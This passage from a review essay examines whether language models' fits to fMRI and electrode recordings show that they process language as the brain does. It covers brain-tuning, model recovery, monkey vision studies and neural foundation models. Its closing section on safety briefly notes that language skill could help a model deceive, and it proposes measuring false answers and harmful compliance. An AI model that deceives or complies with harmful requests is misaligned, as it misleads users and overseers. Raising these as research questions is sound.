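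The sparse autoencoder had learned its features in order, from general ones that roughly reconstruct the layer to ones that fill in fine detail. The regressions relied disproportionately on the first 128 features, only 0.4% of the total. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the brain matches the model's main features, not its idiosyncrasies.

This seems to conflict with Paris and Finn's finding that the most variable directions are not the most useful ones. Both results can hold if the useful features are fairly general but are not the largest sources of variation. Using only 200 sentences also favours general features, because a feature for a narrow topic may be active in only one or two of them. The researchers checked that the detailed features weren't inactive, but rarely active features would still be hard to estimate.

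One of the two features that the regressions selected most often tracked the number of tokens in a sentence. All the sentences had the same number of words, so the token count depended on how many rare words the tokeniser had split into pieces. This feature may well reflect a real effect of word frequency in the brain, but that effect can be measured without a language model.

Using this method, the researchers also found an unexpected group of voxels that responded to sentences about people. These voxels responded reliably but did not fit the main known patterns. The researchers then searched for the same response profile anywhere else in the left hemisphere. In five of the eight participants, 80% of the matching voxels lay near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, in an area that other studies link to thinking about other people's minds. The other three participants did not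 clearly show the pattern.

Kolling and Toneva chose 65 named properties of meaning in advance and compared how well these and LLaMA2-7B predicted fMRI recordings. LLaMA2-7B explained 3.9% of the variance in the recordings and the properties explained 2.8%. LLaMA2-7B also explained nearly all of that 2.8%, so the properties overlap with 71% of the variance the model explained. The remaining 29% may come partly from the model's longer context, which was at least 256 words, compared with 10 for the properties.

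The 71% is probably too high an estimate of the role of meaning. Both sets of features reflected word rate, which the regressions did not include separately, so any variance word rate explains would count as shared meaning.

### Which words the predictions depend on

*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2026) compares the words that matter for predicting brain responses with those that matter for predicting the next word. It uses input attribution, which estimates how much each word in the context contributes to a model's output. The main method gradually changes the input from a neutral baseline to the real text and adds up how sensitive the prediction error is to each word along the way.

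The researchers used fMRI recordings from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, and five language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. For each stretch of text, they used attribution to estimate how much each word contributed to the error in predicting the brain response, and then to the error in predicting the next word. They ranked the words for each task and took the smallest set that accounted for a given share of the total attribution. To compare the two sets, they divided the number of words in both by the number in either.

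The words that made up the top 10% of the attribution for brain prediction and for next-word prediction overlapped by only about 0.1 to 0.2, though this was still above chance. Next-word prediction depended more on words that carried grammatical information and on the beginning and end of the context, while brain prediction depended more on meaning and on story elements such as characters and actions. At a 60% attribution threshold, the important words covered about 28% of the text's semantic features for brain prediction and 13% for next-word prediction. The main differences also appeared in a second fMRI data set and with other attribution methods.

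Part of the difference comes from the tasks. An fMRI response reflects several seconds of text, or about 16 words with the four TRs that Proietti and colleagues used, whereas the next word often depends on the last few. The main patterns were the same when they repeated the analysis with one and two TRs, but even one TR covers four words, which the blood response blurs together.

The low overlap fits feature discovery well. In learning to predict the next word, all five models learned information about characters and events that a regression can use to predict brain responses. The researchers interpret their result similarly, as two different uses of the same representations. The low overlap is weaker evidence about whether readers predict words, because a brain that did so would also have to track characters and events, and fMRI may detect this tracking more easily than a brief prediction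 of a single word.

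## Tests that change the model or the stimulus

In natural stories, sentences with complicated grammar also tend to be longer, contain rarer words and be harder to predict. A brain region that responds only to grammar will therefore also seem to respond to sentence length. Variance partitioning can't show which of the two is responsible for the variance they share, and a longer recording doesn't help, because the features occur together in the language itself.

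Researchers can avoid this problem by writing stimuli in which the features vary separately. They can also test a model's predictions on stimuli unlike those used to fit it, or alter the model and measure what else changes.

### Same words, different roles

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words with the roles swapped. A model that averages static word vectors gives both sentences the same vector. Natural stories contain few such pairs, so a model can predict the brain's responses to stories fairly well without representing roles. When Kauf and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence before giving it to a language model, the model's brain score fell only modestly.

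For *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18, using similar words within each set. One set started from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". They added details, replaced words or swapped roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". They analysed fMRI recordings from 30 people, most of whom read every sentence four times.

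The researchers used RSA to test whether sentences that were similar in a model also produced similar activity in the brain's language network. The table shows the results for the 918 pairs in which both sentences came from the same set. The last column compares the models with similarity ratings from about 500 other people.

| Model | How it represents a sentence | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with human ratings |
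|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | One average of static vectors, without word order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | Sentence vectors from five models, with their results averaged | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Role-based vectors | A separate average for each role, such as agent or location | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| Meaning graph | A network of concepts and the relations between them | 0.047 | 0.533 |

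The negative correlations come from the swapped pairs. Averaged word vectors represent the sentences in these pairs as very similar, but the sentences produced relatively different brain activity. Across all 5,778 pairs, most of which shared few words, every model correlated positively with brain activity. Transformers beat averaged vectors by only 0.001 on this full set, so the usual kind of comparison would have missed the difference.

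Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine word meanings and roles as the brain does. Using a different layer would probably not have changed this conclusion. In Llama 3, two early layers had slightly positive correlations, but they mostly reflected sentence length and visual similarity. All later layers had negative correlations.

The human ratings had almost no correlation with the brain activity, which makes the result harder to interpret. A model that reproduced people's judgements of meaning perfectly would have scored about zero on the brain data, not far from the transformers' −0.045. The researchers suggest that the ratings and the brain activity may differ because the raters compared pairs of sentences, while the people in the scanner read one at a time. Whatever the reason, a low score on these recordings is weak evidence that a model represents meaning differently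 from people.

The study rules out shared words as the reason for the role-based model's success, but other properties of the sentences could still contribute. Any two long sentences produced similar brain activity, regardless of their meaning. The ranking of the models stayed the same after controls for this effect of length and for activity in early visual areas. However, the role-based model matched other brain regions about as well as it matched the language network, and the meaning graph matched visual cortex best.

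A reviewer of the study's first version, *When word order matters*, objected that RSA doesn't reveal what a model encodes. Information about roles could be present in a transformer but have little effect on the distances between sentences. *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* calls a similar test of language models stringent because roles have to influence the model's overall organisation more than sentence form does. Fodor and colleagues accept that transformers can represent roles, and they used GPT-4 to label the roles for their role-based model.

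### Using a model to choose sentences

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) tested whether an encoding model could find sentences that produce unusually strong or weak responses. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner. The researchers averaged the activity of the left-hemisphere language network into one number per sentence and fitted a ridge regression to predict that number from a middle layer of GPT-2 XL. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the responses at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

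The researchers then ran about 1.8 million sentences through the encoding model. They picked the 250 with the highest predicted responses, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the 250 with the lowest, such as "We were sitting on the couch". Three new participants read these sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. Their responses were 85.7% higher for the high-prediction sentences than for the originals, and 97.5% lower for the low-prediction sentences.

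When four more people read the sentences in blocks, each containing one kind of sentence, the differences were 12.9% and 56.6%. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. In another experiment, an algorithm rewrote sentences to raise or lower the predicted response. The sentences meant to raise activity raised it by 57%, but those meant to lower it did not, probably because many of the rewritten sentences resembled lists of words.

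This test is harder than predicting held-out sentences from the original sample. If the regression had relied on coincidences in the first 1,000 sentences or quirks of the first five readers, its most extreme predictions would probably have failed with new sentences and new people.

But the experiment doesn't separate features that usually occur together. A search for the highest predicted response selects sentences that are surprising, ungrammatical and implausible all at once. Surprisal alone correlated at 0.30 with responses to the original sentences, averaged over ten people. The encoding model's predictions also correlated at 0.30 with the new participants' responses, averaged over three people. The different numbers of people mean the two figures aren't directly comparable, but surprisal may provide much of the information the encoding model uses.

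The strongest responses may therefore reflect the extra effort of reading odd sentences. Researchers could test this by choosing sentences by surprisal alone and measuring whether they change activity as much. The encoding model predicted only the average strength of the response, so its success doesn't show that GPT-2 XL and the brain represent the content of sentences similarly.

### Predicting responses to unfamiliar films

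The Algonauts 2025 competition tested how well encoding models work on material that differs from their training data. Gifford, Bersch and colleagues (2025) describe the fMRI recordings in *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge*, which come from four people who watched nearly 80 hours of video. Teams trained their models on six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and four films, and could test them on a seventh season. The organisers chose the winner by how well its model predicted brain responses to two hours of other films, which they kept secret until the final week.

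The organisers' model, a linear regression on visual, sound and language features, had an average correlation of 0.20 on the new season of *Friends* but 0.09 on the unfamiliar films. Judging by the squared correlations, it explained about a fifth as much variance on the films as on *Friends*. Part of the drop may come from noisier recordings, since the scores weren't divided by a noise ceiling. Even so, a new episode of a familiar series is a much easier test than a new film.

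The winning model, TRIBE, scored 0.215 on the unfamiliar films, higher than the organisers' model had scored on *Friends*. Much of what TRIBE learned was therefore not specific to the characters, voices and sets of the training material. One test film was a silent black-and-white Charlie Chaplin film. *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (Scotti and Tripathy, 2025) suggests that TRIBE performed well on it because its developers randomly left out the sound, text or video during training.

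Gifford and colleagues hoped that unfamiliar films would separate models that score equally well on familiar material. The top entries still had very similar scores, although their architectures were quite different. The fourth-placed entry, from Scotti and Tripathy's own team, was entirely linear and scored 0.209. Scotti and Tripathy attribute the final order mainly to how each team averaged the predictions of many versions of its model, so the ranking is weak evidence of which architecture is most like the brain.

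The test also doesn't remove most nuisance features. Loudness, movement and the presence of speech affect brain activity during any film, so a model that relies on them can generalise well. Because the same four people provided both the training and test recordings, the competition didn't test whether the models generalise to new viewers.

### Training a model on brain recordings

Brain-tuning changes the model by training it on brain recordings. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) added a linear layer to a speech model and trained the two together to predict fMRI responses to stories. This adjusted the speech model's own weights, which an ordinary encoding model leaves fixed. The study tuned a separate copy of the model for each of eight listeners, using 24 stories for training and holding out one for testing.

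After tuning, the brain score in language regions rose by about 30% on the held-out story for two of the three speech models, Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Whisper's encoder didn't improve significantly, and no model improved in primary auditory cortex.

The researchers also tested how much the scores depended on the sound of speech. They predicted each model's activations from features such as the sound spectrum and groups of neighbouring phonemes, subtracted these predictions from the activations and recalculated the brain score. If the score dropped from 0.30 to 0.12, for example, they would attribute 60% of it to sound. This share fell in language regions for all three models, including Whisper.

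Brain-tuned models also did better on most of the other tasks tested, such as identifying words and phonemes, but not consistently on recognising emotions. To find out why, the researchers trained comparison models on other targets.

| Training target | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI responses in shuffled blocks | Any extra training on brain data helps | Lower brain scores and no general improvement on tasks |
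| The stories' sound alone | Hearing more stories helps | Task results similar to the original models |
| Activations of a larger speech model | Any rich target helps | Lower brain scores, and usually smaller gains on tasks than brain-tuning |
| Activations of text models | Information about meaning helps, whatever its source | Gains on the two tasks that brain-tuning improved most |

The first two controls show that the recordings have to match the stories and that the stories alone aren't enough. The last one leaves open a simpler explanation for the better task results. fMRI responses contain information about meaning, which speech models often lack, and a text model can provide the same kind of information without brain recordings.

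A follow-up study, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025), supports this explanation. Moussa and Toneva tuned each model on combined recordings from three people, about 16 hours per person. On two language tasks, the brain-tuned version of Wav2vec 2.0 matched a version tuned on LLaMA-2's activations only when tuned on the larger amounts of brain data.

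Brain-tuning had a clearer advantage in predicting brain recordings. For people whose recordings weren't used in tuning, an encoding model built on the tuned model needed about a fifth as much data to match the original model's best score. With all the data, scores rose by up to 50%. They also rose for 16 people in another data set, who listened to a different story. Tuning on text-model activations or on sound alone didn't produce the same steady improvement with more data.

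The tuned models must therefore have learned something common to different people's brain responses, though not necessarily only about language. Training on fMRI may also teach a model to combine speech over several seconds in a way that suits the slow blood response, which would help it predict anyone's fMRI recordings.

### Training a model to predict the brain badly

If brain-tuning improves a model's language abilities, removing its match with the brain might harm them. Merlin and Toneva tested this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* with BERT, GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They used two fMRI data sets, recorded while people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

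Their method trains a model to keep predicting words while it loses information about the brain responses:

1. The model processes a passage, and its activations go to two output layers. One predicts words and the other predicts the fMRI response.
2. Training adjusts the brain-predicting layer to make its predictions as accurate as possible.
3. When the learning signal from that layer reaches the rest of the model, the software reverses its sign. The model's weights then change in the direction that makes brain prediction harder.
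4. The learning signal from the word-predicting layer keeps its normal sign, so the model continues to learn to predict words.

The score for brain prediction is the squared correlation between predicted and recorded responses, which is lowest when the correlation is zero. With an ordinary correlation, the reversed signal would push the score towards −1, and a linear layer could recover the information by changing the sign of its weights.

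This kind of training could damage a model regardless of what it removes. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained comparison models the same way, but shuffled the order of the fMRI images so that they no longer matched the text. They compared a pair of models only if the misaligned model predicted the brain recordings significantly worse than its comparison model and the two didn't differ significantly in predicting words. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, the models trained on six of the eight participants' recordings met these conditions.

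The researchers then tested the models on more than 200 data sets covering grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and the structure of texts. For each data set, they trained a small classifier on each model's activations, for example to identify parts of speech. They counted a win for a model when it scored significantly higher than the other model in its pair.

Overall, the comparison models won significantly more often than the misaligned ones. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama with both fMRI data sets. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055). GPT-2's results were inconsistent for the *Moth* stories, where the training had removed less of the match with the brain. Averaged over all models and data sets, none of the five areas of language showed a significant difference on its own. The win counts also don't show how large the losses were.

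The comparison models rule out several explanations, including extra training on the stories and the presence of a reversed learning signal, but they don't fully separate the effects of losing the match with the brain recordings from other effects of the training. Shuffled fMRI images have no consistent relation to the text, so the brain-predicting layer can learn little that generalises, and its reversed signal can remove little specific information. Correctly ordered images give the training a consistent target, so training with them may change the model's activations much more.

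Merlin and Toneva checked word prediction on held-out parts of the same stories, but the language tests used other texts. A misaligned model could therefore have kept its ability to predict words in *Harry Potter* and lost some of it elsewhere. There were also few comparisons per participant, so finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the two models predicted words equally well.

Even if losing this information caused the poorer results, its connection with the brain might not matter. Brain responses to text depend on word meaning, sentence length and sentence structure. Training a model to hide everything that predicts those responses will remove some of this information, and the tests measure much of it, including sentence length. The results fit Antonello and Huth's feature discovery explanation as well as they fit Merlin and Toneva's conclusion that a match with the brain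 is important for language ability.

They also brain-tuned the three models, and the tuned versions beat the comparison models on both data sets. The comparison models had been trained with a reversed signal, which may have slightly damaged them, so beating them is less impressive. The tuned versions were significantly better overall than the original models in four of the six combinations of model and data set.

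A stricter control would use the same method to remove information that is unrelated to the brain recordings but equally easy to predict from the model's activations. Researchers could choose random combinations of activations to remove and adjust the training until it changed the model as much as removing the brain-related information did. If the model's scores on language tests fell just as much, the drop would come from losing information in general. If they fell less, the information that predicts brain responses would be unusually important for language, although a text model might still supply it without brain data.

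## Whether a good fit shows that a model works as the brain does

A model that processed language exactly as the brain does would predict brain activity very well. But a model can also predict brain activity for other reasons, so a good score doesn't by itself prove that the model works as the brain does, even after researchers have ruled out leakage, nuisance features and chance.

### Four claims of increasing strength

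Researchers have used good scores to support four different claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one above it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model's features carry information that the brain signal also carries | Predictions of held-out recordings that beat nuisance features and control models |
| The model and the brain organise this information alike | Similar distances between stimuli, good prediction in both directions, and similar patterns across brain regions |
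| They compute it by the same steps | Matching intermediate stages in the same order, and similar effects when researchers disturb the same stage in both |
| The model explains the brain | An account of which parts of the model matter and why, which correctly predicts new experiments on the brain |

Most studies comparing models with brains provide evidence only about information that the two share, and a score alone isn't enough to identify that information. *SCRIBE* (2026) used interpretable features of meaning and the activations of Llama2-7B to predict brain responses. The activations predicted them better, but *SCRIBE* notes that this doesn't establish which linguistic information was responsible. In frontal language areas, the activations shared more of their explained variance with features of sentence structure than the meaning features did.

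Two models can carry the same information but organise it differently. Suppose each has two activations, one for whether an object is alive and one for its size. An elephant is alive and large, a mouse is alive and small, and a car is large but not alive. In model A, the activation for being alive varies ten times as much as the one for size, so the elephant is close to the mouse and far from the car. In model B, size varies ten times as much, so the elephant is close to the car. A regression can rescale the activations through its weights, so without a penalty on large weights, the two models will predict every voxel equally well.

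Systems can also reach the same result by different steps. One person might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, so only their intermediate results show that they used different methods. This is why researchers are so interested in the order in which a model's layers match the brain, although that order may partly come from the order of the words.

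Even a model that followed the brain's steps exactly might not explain them. A perfect copy of a brain would be as hard to understand as the original until someone worked out which of its parts mattered.

### The case for a shared code

Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, make a detailed case that language models and brains share more than some information. They argue against a long tradition in linguistics that treats language as a set of rules for combining symbols. On this view, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", because any name can fill either place in the pattern "X loves Y".

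Nastase and colleagues propose instead that language models and the brain both use a population code, in which a pattern of activity across many units represents each word and no single unit stands for one word or rule. Both learn these patterns from the statistics of language in context. English speakers say, for example, that something "drove her crazy" or "drove her bananas", but not that it "drove her sad". A language model learns which adjectives people use after "drove her" in the same way that it learns regular grammar, whereas a linguist might look for a rule that separates the two kinds of adjective.

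They support this with several kinds of recording:

- Single neurons in language areas respond to mixtures of linguistic features, and their responses depend heavily on context. Units in language models behave similarly.
- In the inferior frontal gyrus, a weighted sum of a language model's activations predicted the pattern of activity for words left out of the fitting. This suggests that the relations between words are similar in the model and the brain.
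- Areas across the language network respond both to how many words form a phrase and to what the words mean. Language models also represent grammar and meaning in the same units.
- In about 100 hours of natural conversation, activations from the speech model Whisper predicted brain activity much better than labels for phonemes and parts of speech did. Researchers could partly recover these categories from Whisper's activations, although the model doesn't use them as explicit symbols.
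- When pairs of epilepsy patients talked face to face, GPT-2 vectors predicted activity in the speaker's brain just before each word and in the listener's brain after it.

The conversations also illustrate why Nastase and colleagues emphasise the relations between patterns. No two people have matching neurons, so a speaker's pattern for "queen" would mean nothing if someone copied it into a listener's brain. People can still understand each other if "queen" relates to "king" and "woman" in similar ways in both brains. A language model could share those relations, despite its very different hardware.

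Nastase and colleagues write that a good linear fit doesn't, on its own, show that the brain uses an architecture or algorithm similar to a language model's. They also list large differences between the two. A person would need thousands of years to read the text used to train a recent GPT model. A transformer keeps exact access to thousands of earlier tokens, while a listener has to condense what they've heard before the next words arrive. They argue that both systems have converged on a similar format for representing language.

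In their conclusion they go further, describing the success of language models as "rooted in the same computational principles that govern biological brains". That is a claim about how the two systems compute, and it needs more evidence than a shared format.

The shared format, a population code, is also not specific to trained language models and the brain's language areas. Nastase and colleagues note that population codes are found almost everywhere in the brain, including in areas for vision and movement. Vision models and language models with random weights use them too. To single out trained language models, researchers have to show that the particular relations between patterns match those in the brain, and do so better than in control models.

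The comparison with phonemes and parts of speech has a similar limit. Whisper's vectors can also reflect loudness, pace and the speaker's voice, which a list of phonemes leaves out. The vectors' better fit therefore shows that the recordings contain information beyond those categories, but the brain may still use the categories.

### Constraining a mechanism without identifying it

In a reply from September 2026, Murphy argues that a match between a model and the brain can constrain hypotheses about mechanism but doesn't identify the mechanism. The review *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) takes a similar position, calling such matches a "valuable intermediate level of evidence". It gives the example of attention. Language models and people both select relevant information, but a model computes many weights in parallel, while the brain relies on circuits whose activity changes from moment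 to moment.

Model fits can help rule out explanations of brain activity. If word vectors predict activity in a region after researchers have accounted for sound, the region can't be responding to sound alone. If contextual vectors predict activity clearly better than static ones, a theory in which each word always produces the same response is wrong.

But it's hard to tell from a good fit which of the two theories that Nastase and colleagues compare is correct. They report that researchers can approximately recover a sentence's tree-like structure from the distances between a language model's vectors. So if the brain did build explicit trees, a regression could use those vectors to predict the resulting activity. A brain that follows grammatical rules could therefore produce the same good score as one that doesn't.

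Nastase and colleagues warn that being able to decode a grammatical category from a language model's activations doesn't mean that the category drives the model's computations. Similarly, finding a model's features in a brain recording doesn't show that the brain computes with them.

Nastase and colleagues' discussion of prediction has another weakness. They cite pre-onset encoding as support for prediction in the brain, although passive control systems also show it and they acknowledge that its meaning is disputed. Regressions fitted to brain activity after a word mostly fail on activity before it. The team considers this consistent with their theory, because they expect the brain to anticipate a range of possible features rather than activate one word early. They could be right, but if the regressions had worked on the earlier activity, that would probably also have counted as evidence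 of prediction, so the failure adds little support.

One argument in the paper doesn't depend on brain recordings. Language models produce fluent language without anyone building grammatical rules into them, so built-in rules aren't necessary for fluency. This is a serious problem for theories that say language can't be learned without such rules, but it doesn't show which method the human brain uses.

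To find out whether a model works as the brain does, researchers need experiments for which the theories predict different results. Fodor and colleagues, for example, used sentences with swapped roles.

### Language models and monkeys

Language models given only written captions of pictures can predict how people's visual cortex responds to those pictures. Vision models trained with captions also do well. Some researchers have taken these results as evidence that language shapes how people see. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) tested this argument on monkeys, which don't have language. They reasoned that if accurate predictions are evidence of language in the visual system, the same models should fail to predict monkeys' visual responses.

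The researchers used fMRI recordings from four people and electrode recordings from six macaques, all of whom had seen the same 1,000 photographs. The vision models processed the photographs. The 16 language models processed five captions for each photograph, and the researchers averaged the resulting vectors. The table shows average scores for each type of model.

| Brain area | Vision only | Language only | Vision and language |
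|---|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT) | 0.441 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 | 0.348 |

The language models predicted high-level visual areas about equally well in humans and monkeys. They did much worse in early visual areas, so their vectors don't predict every visual response well. Models that better predicted human recordings also tended to better predict monkey recordings, with a rank correlation of 0.64.

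A caption such as "a dog runs along a beach" and the activity in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex both carry information about what is in the picture, which is enough for a regression to succeed. But the language model and the monkey's brain can't have extracted that information by the same steps, because the model received only the caption, written by a person who had already seen the picture.

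A good score doesn't show which problem a system learned to solve. Language models predict visual responses even in monkeys, which never learned language. Similar representations can therefore arise because pictures and captions describe the same world, as Conwell and colleagues suggest. Nastase and colleagues suggest that language models and human brains converged because they solved the same learning problem. The monkey result doesn't refute their theory, because they also say the shared world contributes to the convergence.

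To examine what was unique to people, Conwell and colleagues also predicted the human responses from macaque IT, the best vision model and the best language model, then divided up the explained variance. About 67% was shared between the macaques and at least one of the models. The vision model alone accounted for 18.4% and the language model alone for 14.6%. Since the language model didn't contribute more than the vision model, they concluded that the difference between the species wasn't mainly due to language.

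That conclusion is less secure than the main result. In the reverse analysis, which predicted macaque responses, the language model alone explained almost nothing. The 14.6% in people might therefore include some real influence of language. It might also come from differences between the recordings, since the main monkey analysis covered only the first 150 ms after a picture appeared, while fMRI includes much later activity. The macaques had also seen far fewer kinds of scene, which might contribute to the difference. So the study shows that a language model's score isn't good evidence that language shapes human vision, though language may still shape it.

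### Finding the right model among twenty

When several models predict the same data, researchers usually favour the one with the highest score. It is hard to check whether this picks the right model of the brain, because nobody knows which model is right. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, created a test in which they knew the right model. Instead of brain recordings, they used 4.5 million judgements in which people picked the odd one out from a set of objects.

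Their method, called model recovery, had four steps:

1. Fit a linear transformation of each of 20 vision models to the human judgements, and adjust its predictions to be as variable as people's choices.
2. Choose one model and use it to generate artificial judgements.
3. Fit all 20 models to the artificial judgements and find the one that predicts new ones best.
4. Repeat this with each model as the source of the data.

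More data helped, but even with millions of artificial judgements, the model that had generated the data came out as the best match less than 80% of the time. That is far better than the 5% expected from guessing, but the conditions were also much better than those of most brain studies.

The errors came mainly from the linear transformation, which changed the distances between objects in each model. In the earlier example, such a transformation could bring the elephant and the car close together in model A, as they are in model B. The effective number of dimensions of the transformed features also affected the errors. Avitan and Golan describe a trade-off in which flexible fitting improves predictions but makes it harder to tell which model is right.

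The 80% figure doesn't apply directly to brain recordings. A brain study usually has far fewer trials and more noise, but each trial provides responses from many voxels or electrodes. In model recovery, one of the 20 models had also generated the artificial data. No existing AI model generated the brain's responses, so the highest score in a brain study can at best identify the closest candidate.

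Researchers can make candidate models easier to separate by choosing stimuli for which the models predict different responses. The computational neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses this approach in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). But better stimuli won't help if the fitting is too flexible. If a regression can freely rescale the activations of models A and B, the two models make identical predictions for every possible object. Researchers would have to restrict the fitting as well, or compare the distances directly.

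### Prediction and explanation

The dispute has become more pressing because several groups are training large networks directly on brain recordings. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that these "foundation models" will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink released or began building such models of human or mouse brains in 2026.

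In a debate published in *The Journal of Neuroscience* on November 11, 2026, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debate two questions: does predicting neural recordings accurately bring scientists closer to understanding the brain, and do they need to model the body as well to reach that understanding?

For a network trained on brain recordings, a good score is even weaker evidence that it works as the brain does than it is for a language model, because the network was trained to predict those recordings. GPT-2 learned from text alone, so its match with the brain was at least somewhat surprising.

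The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* uses two scientific successes to illustrate the gap between prediction and explanation. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described a nerve impulse using equations with four variables. The equations predict the shape of the impulse and explain it as the result of sodium flowing quickly into the cell and potassium flowing out more slowly. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts protein structures very accurately but doesn't offer a comparable explanation that a person could reason with.

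The example also shows that an explanation needn't reproduce everything. Hodgkin and Huxley left out most of what happens in a nerve cell. Their equations are useful because they show which few processes matter for the impulse. A network with billions of weights doesn't do this by itself.

The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* is more hopeful. It points out that large groups of neurons follow collective patterns, which researchers can find by recording from different subsets of the same population. These patterns are also similar across individuals and related tasks, so a network can learn them by combining many recordings. On this view, the networks succeed because brain activity has a common structure, and neuroscientists can use the networks to study that structure.

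Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, suggests a way to get from prediction to explanation. Toneva accepts that AI models weren't built to explain the brain, but proposes studying them as biologists study laboratory animals, by altering them and observing the effects. A finding in mice is only a hypothesis about people until researchers test it in people. Similarly, removing part of a network would yield a hypothesis about the brain, which researchers would then need to test in the brain. Even a model that is only a predictive tool, in Höfling and colleagues' sense, could help researchers choose which experiments to run.

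Whether a model also needs a body probably depends on what it is meant to explain. When someone lies in a scanner listening to a story, their movements don't affect the next word. When someone reaches for a cup, each movement changes what they see and feel next, so a model of the brain alone leaves out part of the process. Learning language may be more like reaching than listening. Nastase and colleagues note that infants act on the people around them and observe the results, whereas a language model can't influence its training text. They expect models with bodies and social lives to learn more human-like representations, but recordings of people listening passively are poorly suited to testing this.

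### Whether brain-like models would be safer

Some researchers hope that making AI systems more like brains would make them safer. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) call humans an attractive model for safe AI because people cope well with conditions unlike any they have experienced, explore the world safely and understand what others mean beyond their literal words. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* mentions greater safety and trustworthiness as a possible benefit of language models that match the brain.

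The paper's experiments with brain-misaligned models tested language ability, not safety. Understanding language well could help a model follow instructions, but could also help it deceive.

There is another reason to doubt that a high brain score would make a model trustworthy. For many recordings, the best predictor of one person's brain activity is another person's, and people still lie and harm each other. The recordings mostly come from people listening to stories or looking at pictures, so a match mainly concerns how a model represents its input and gives little evidence of what the model will try to do.

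The hope is more plausible for particular abilities, such as coping with unfamiliar situations. Researchers could test this by tuning one copy of a model on brain recordings and another on activations from a text model, adjusting the training until both did equally well on ordinary language tasks. They could then compare how often each copy gave false answers, complied with harmful requests or failed on unfamiliar material.
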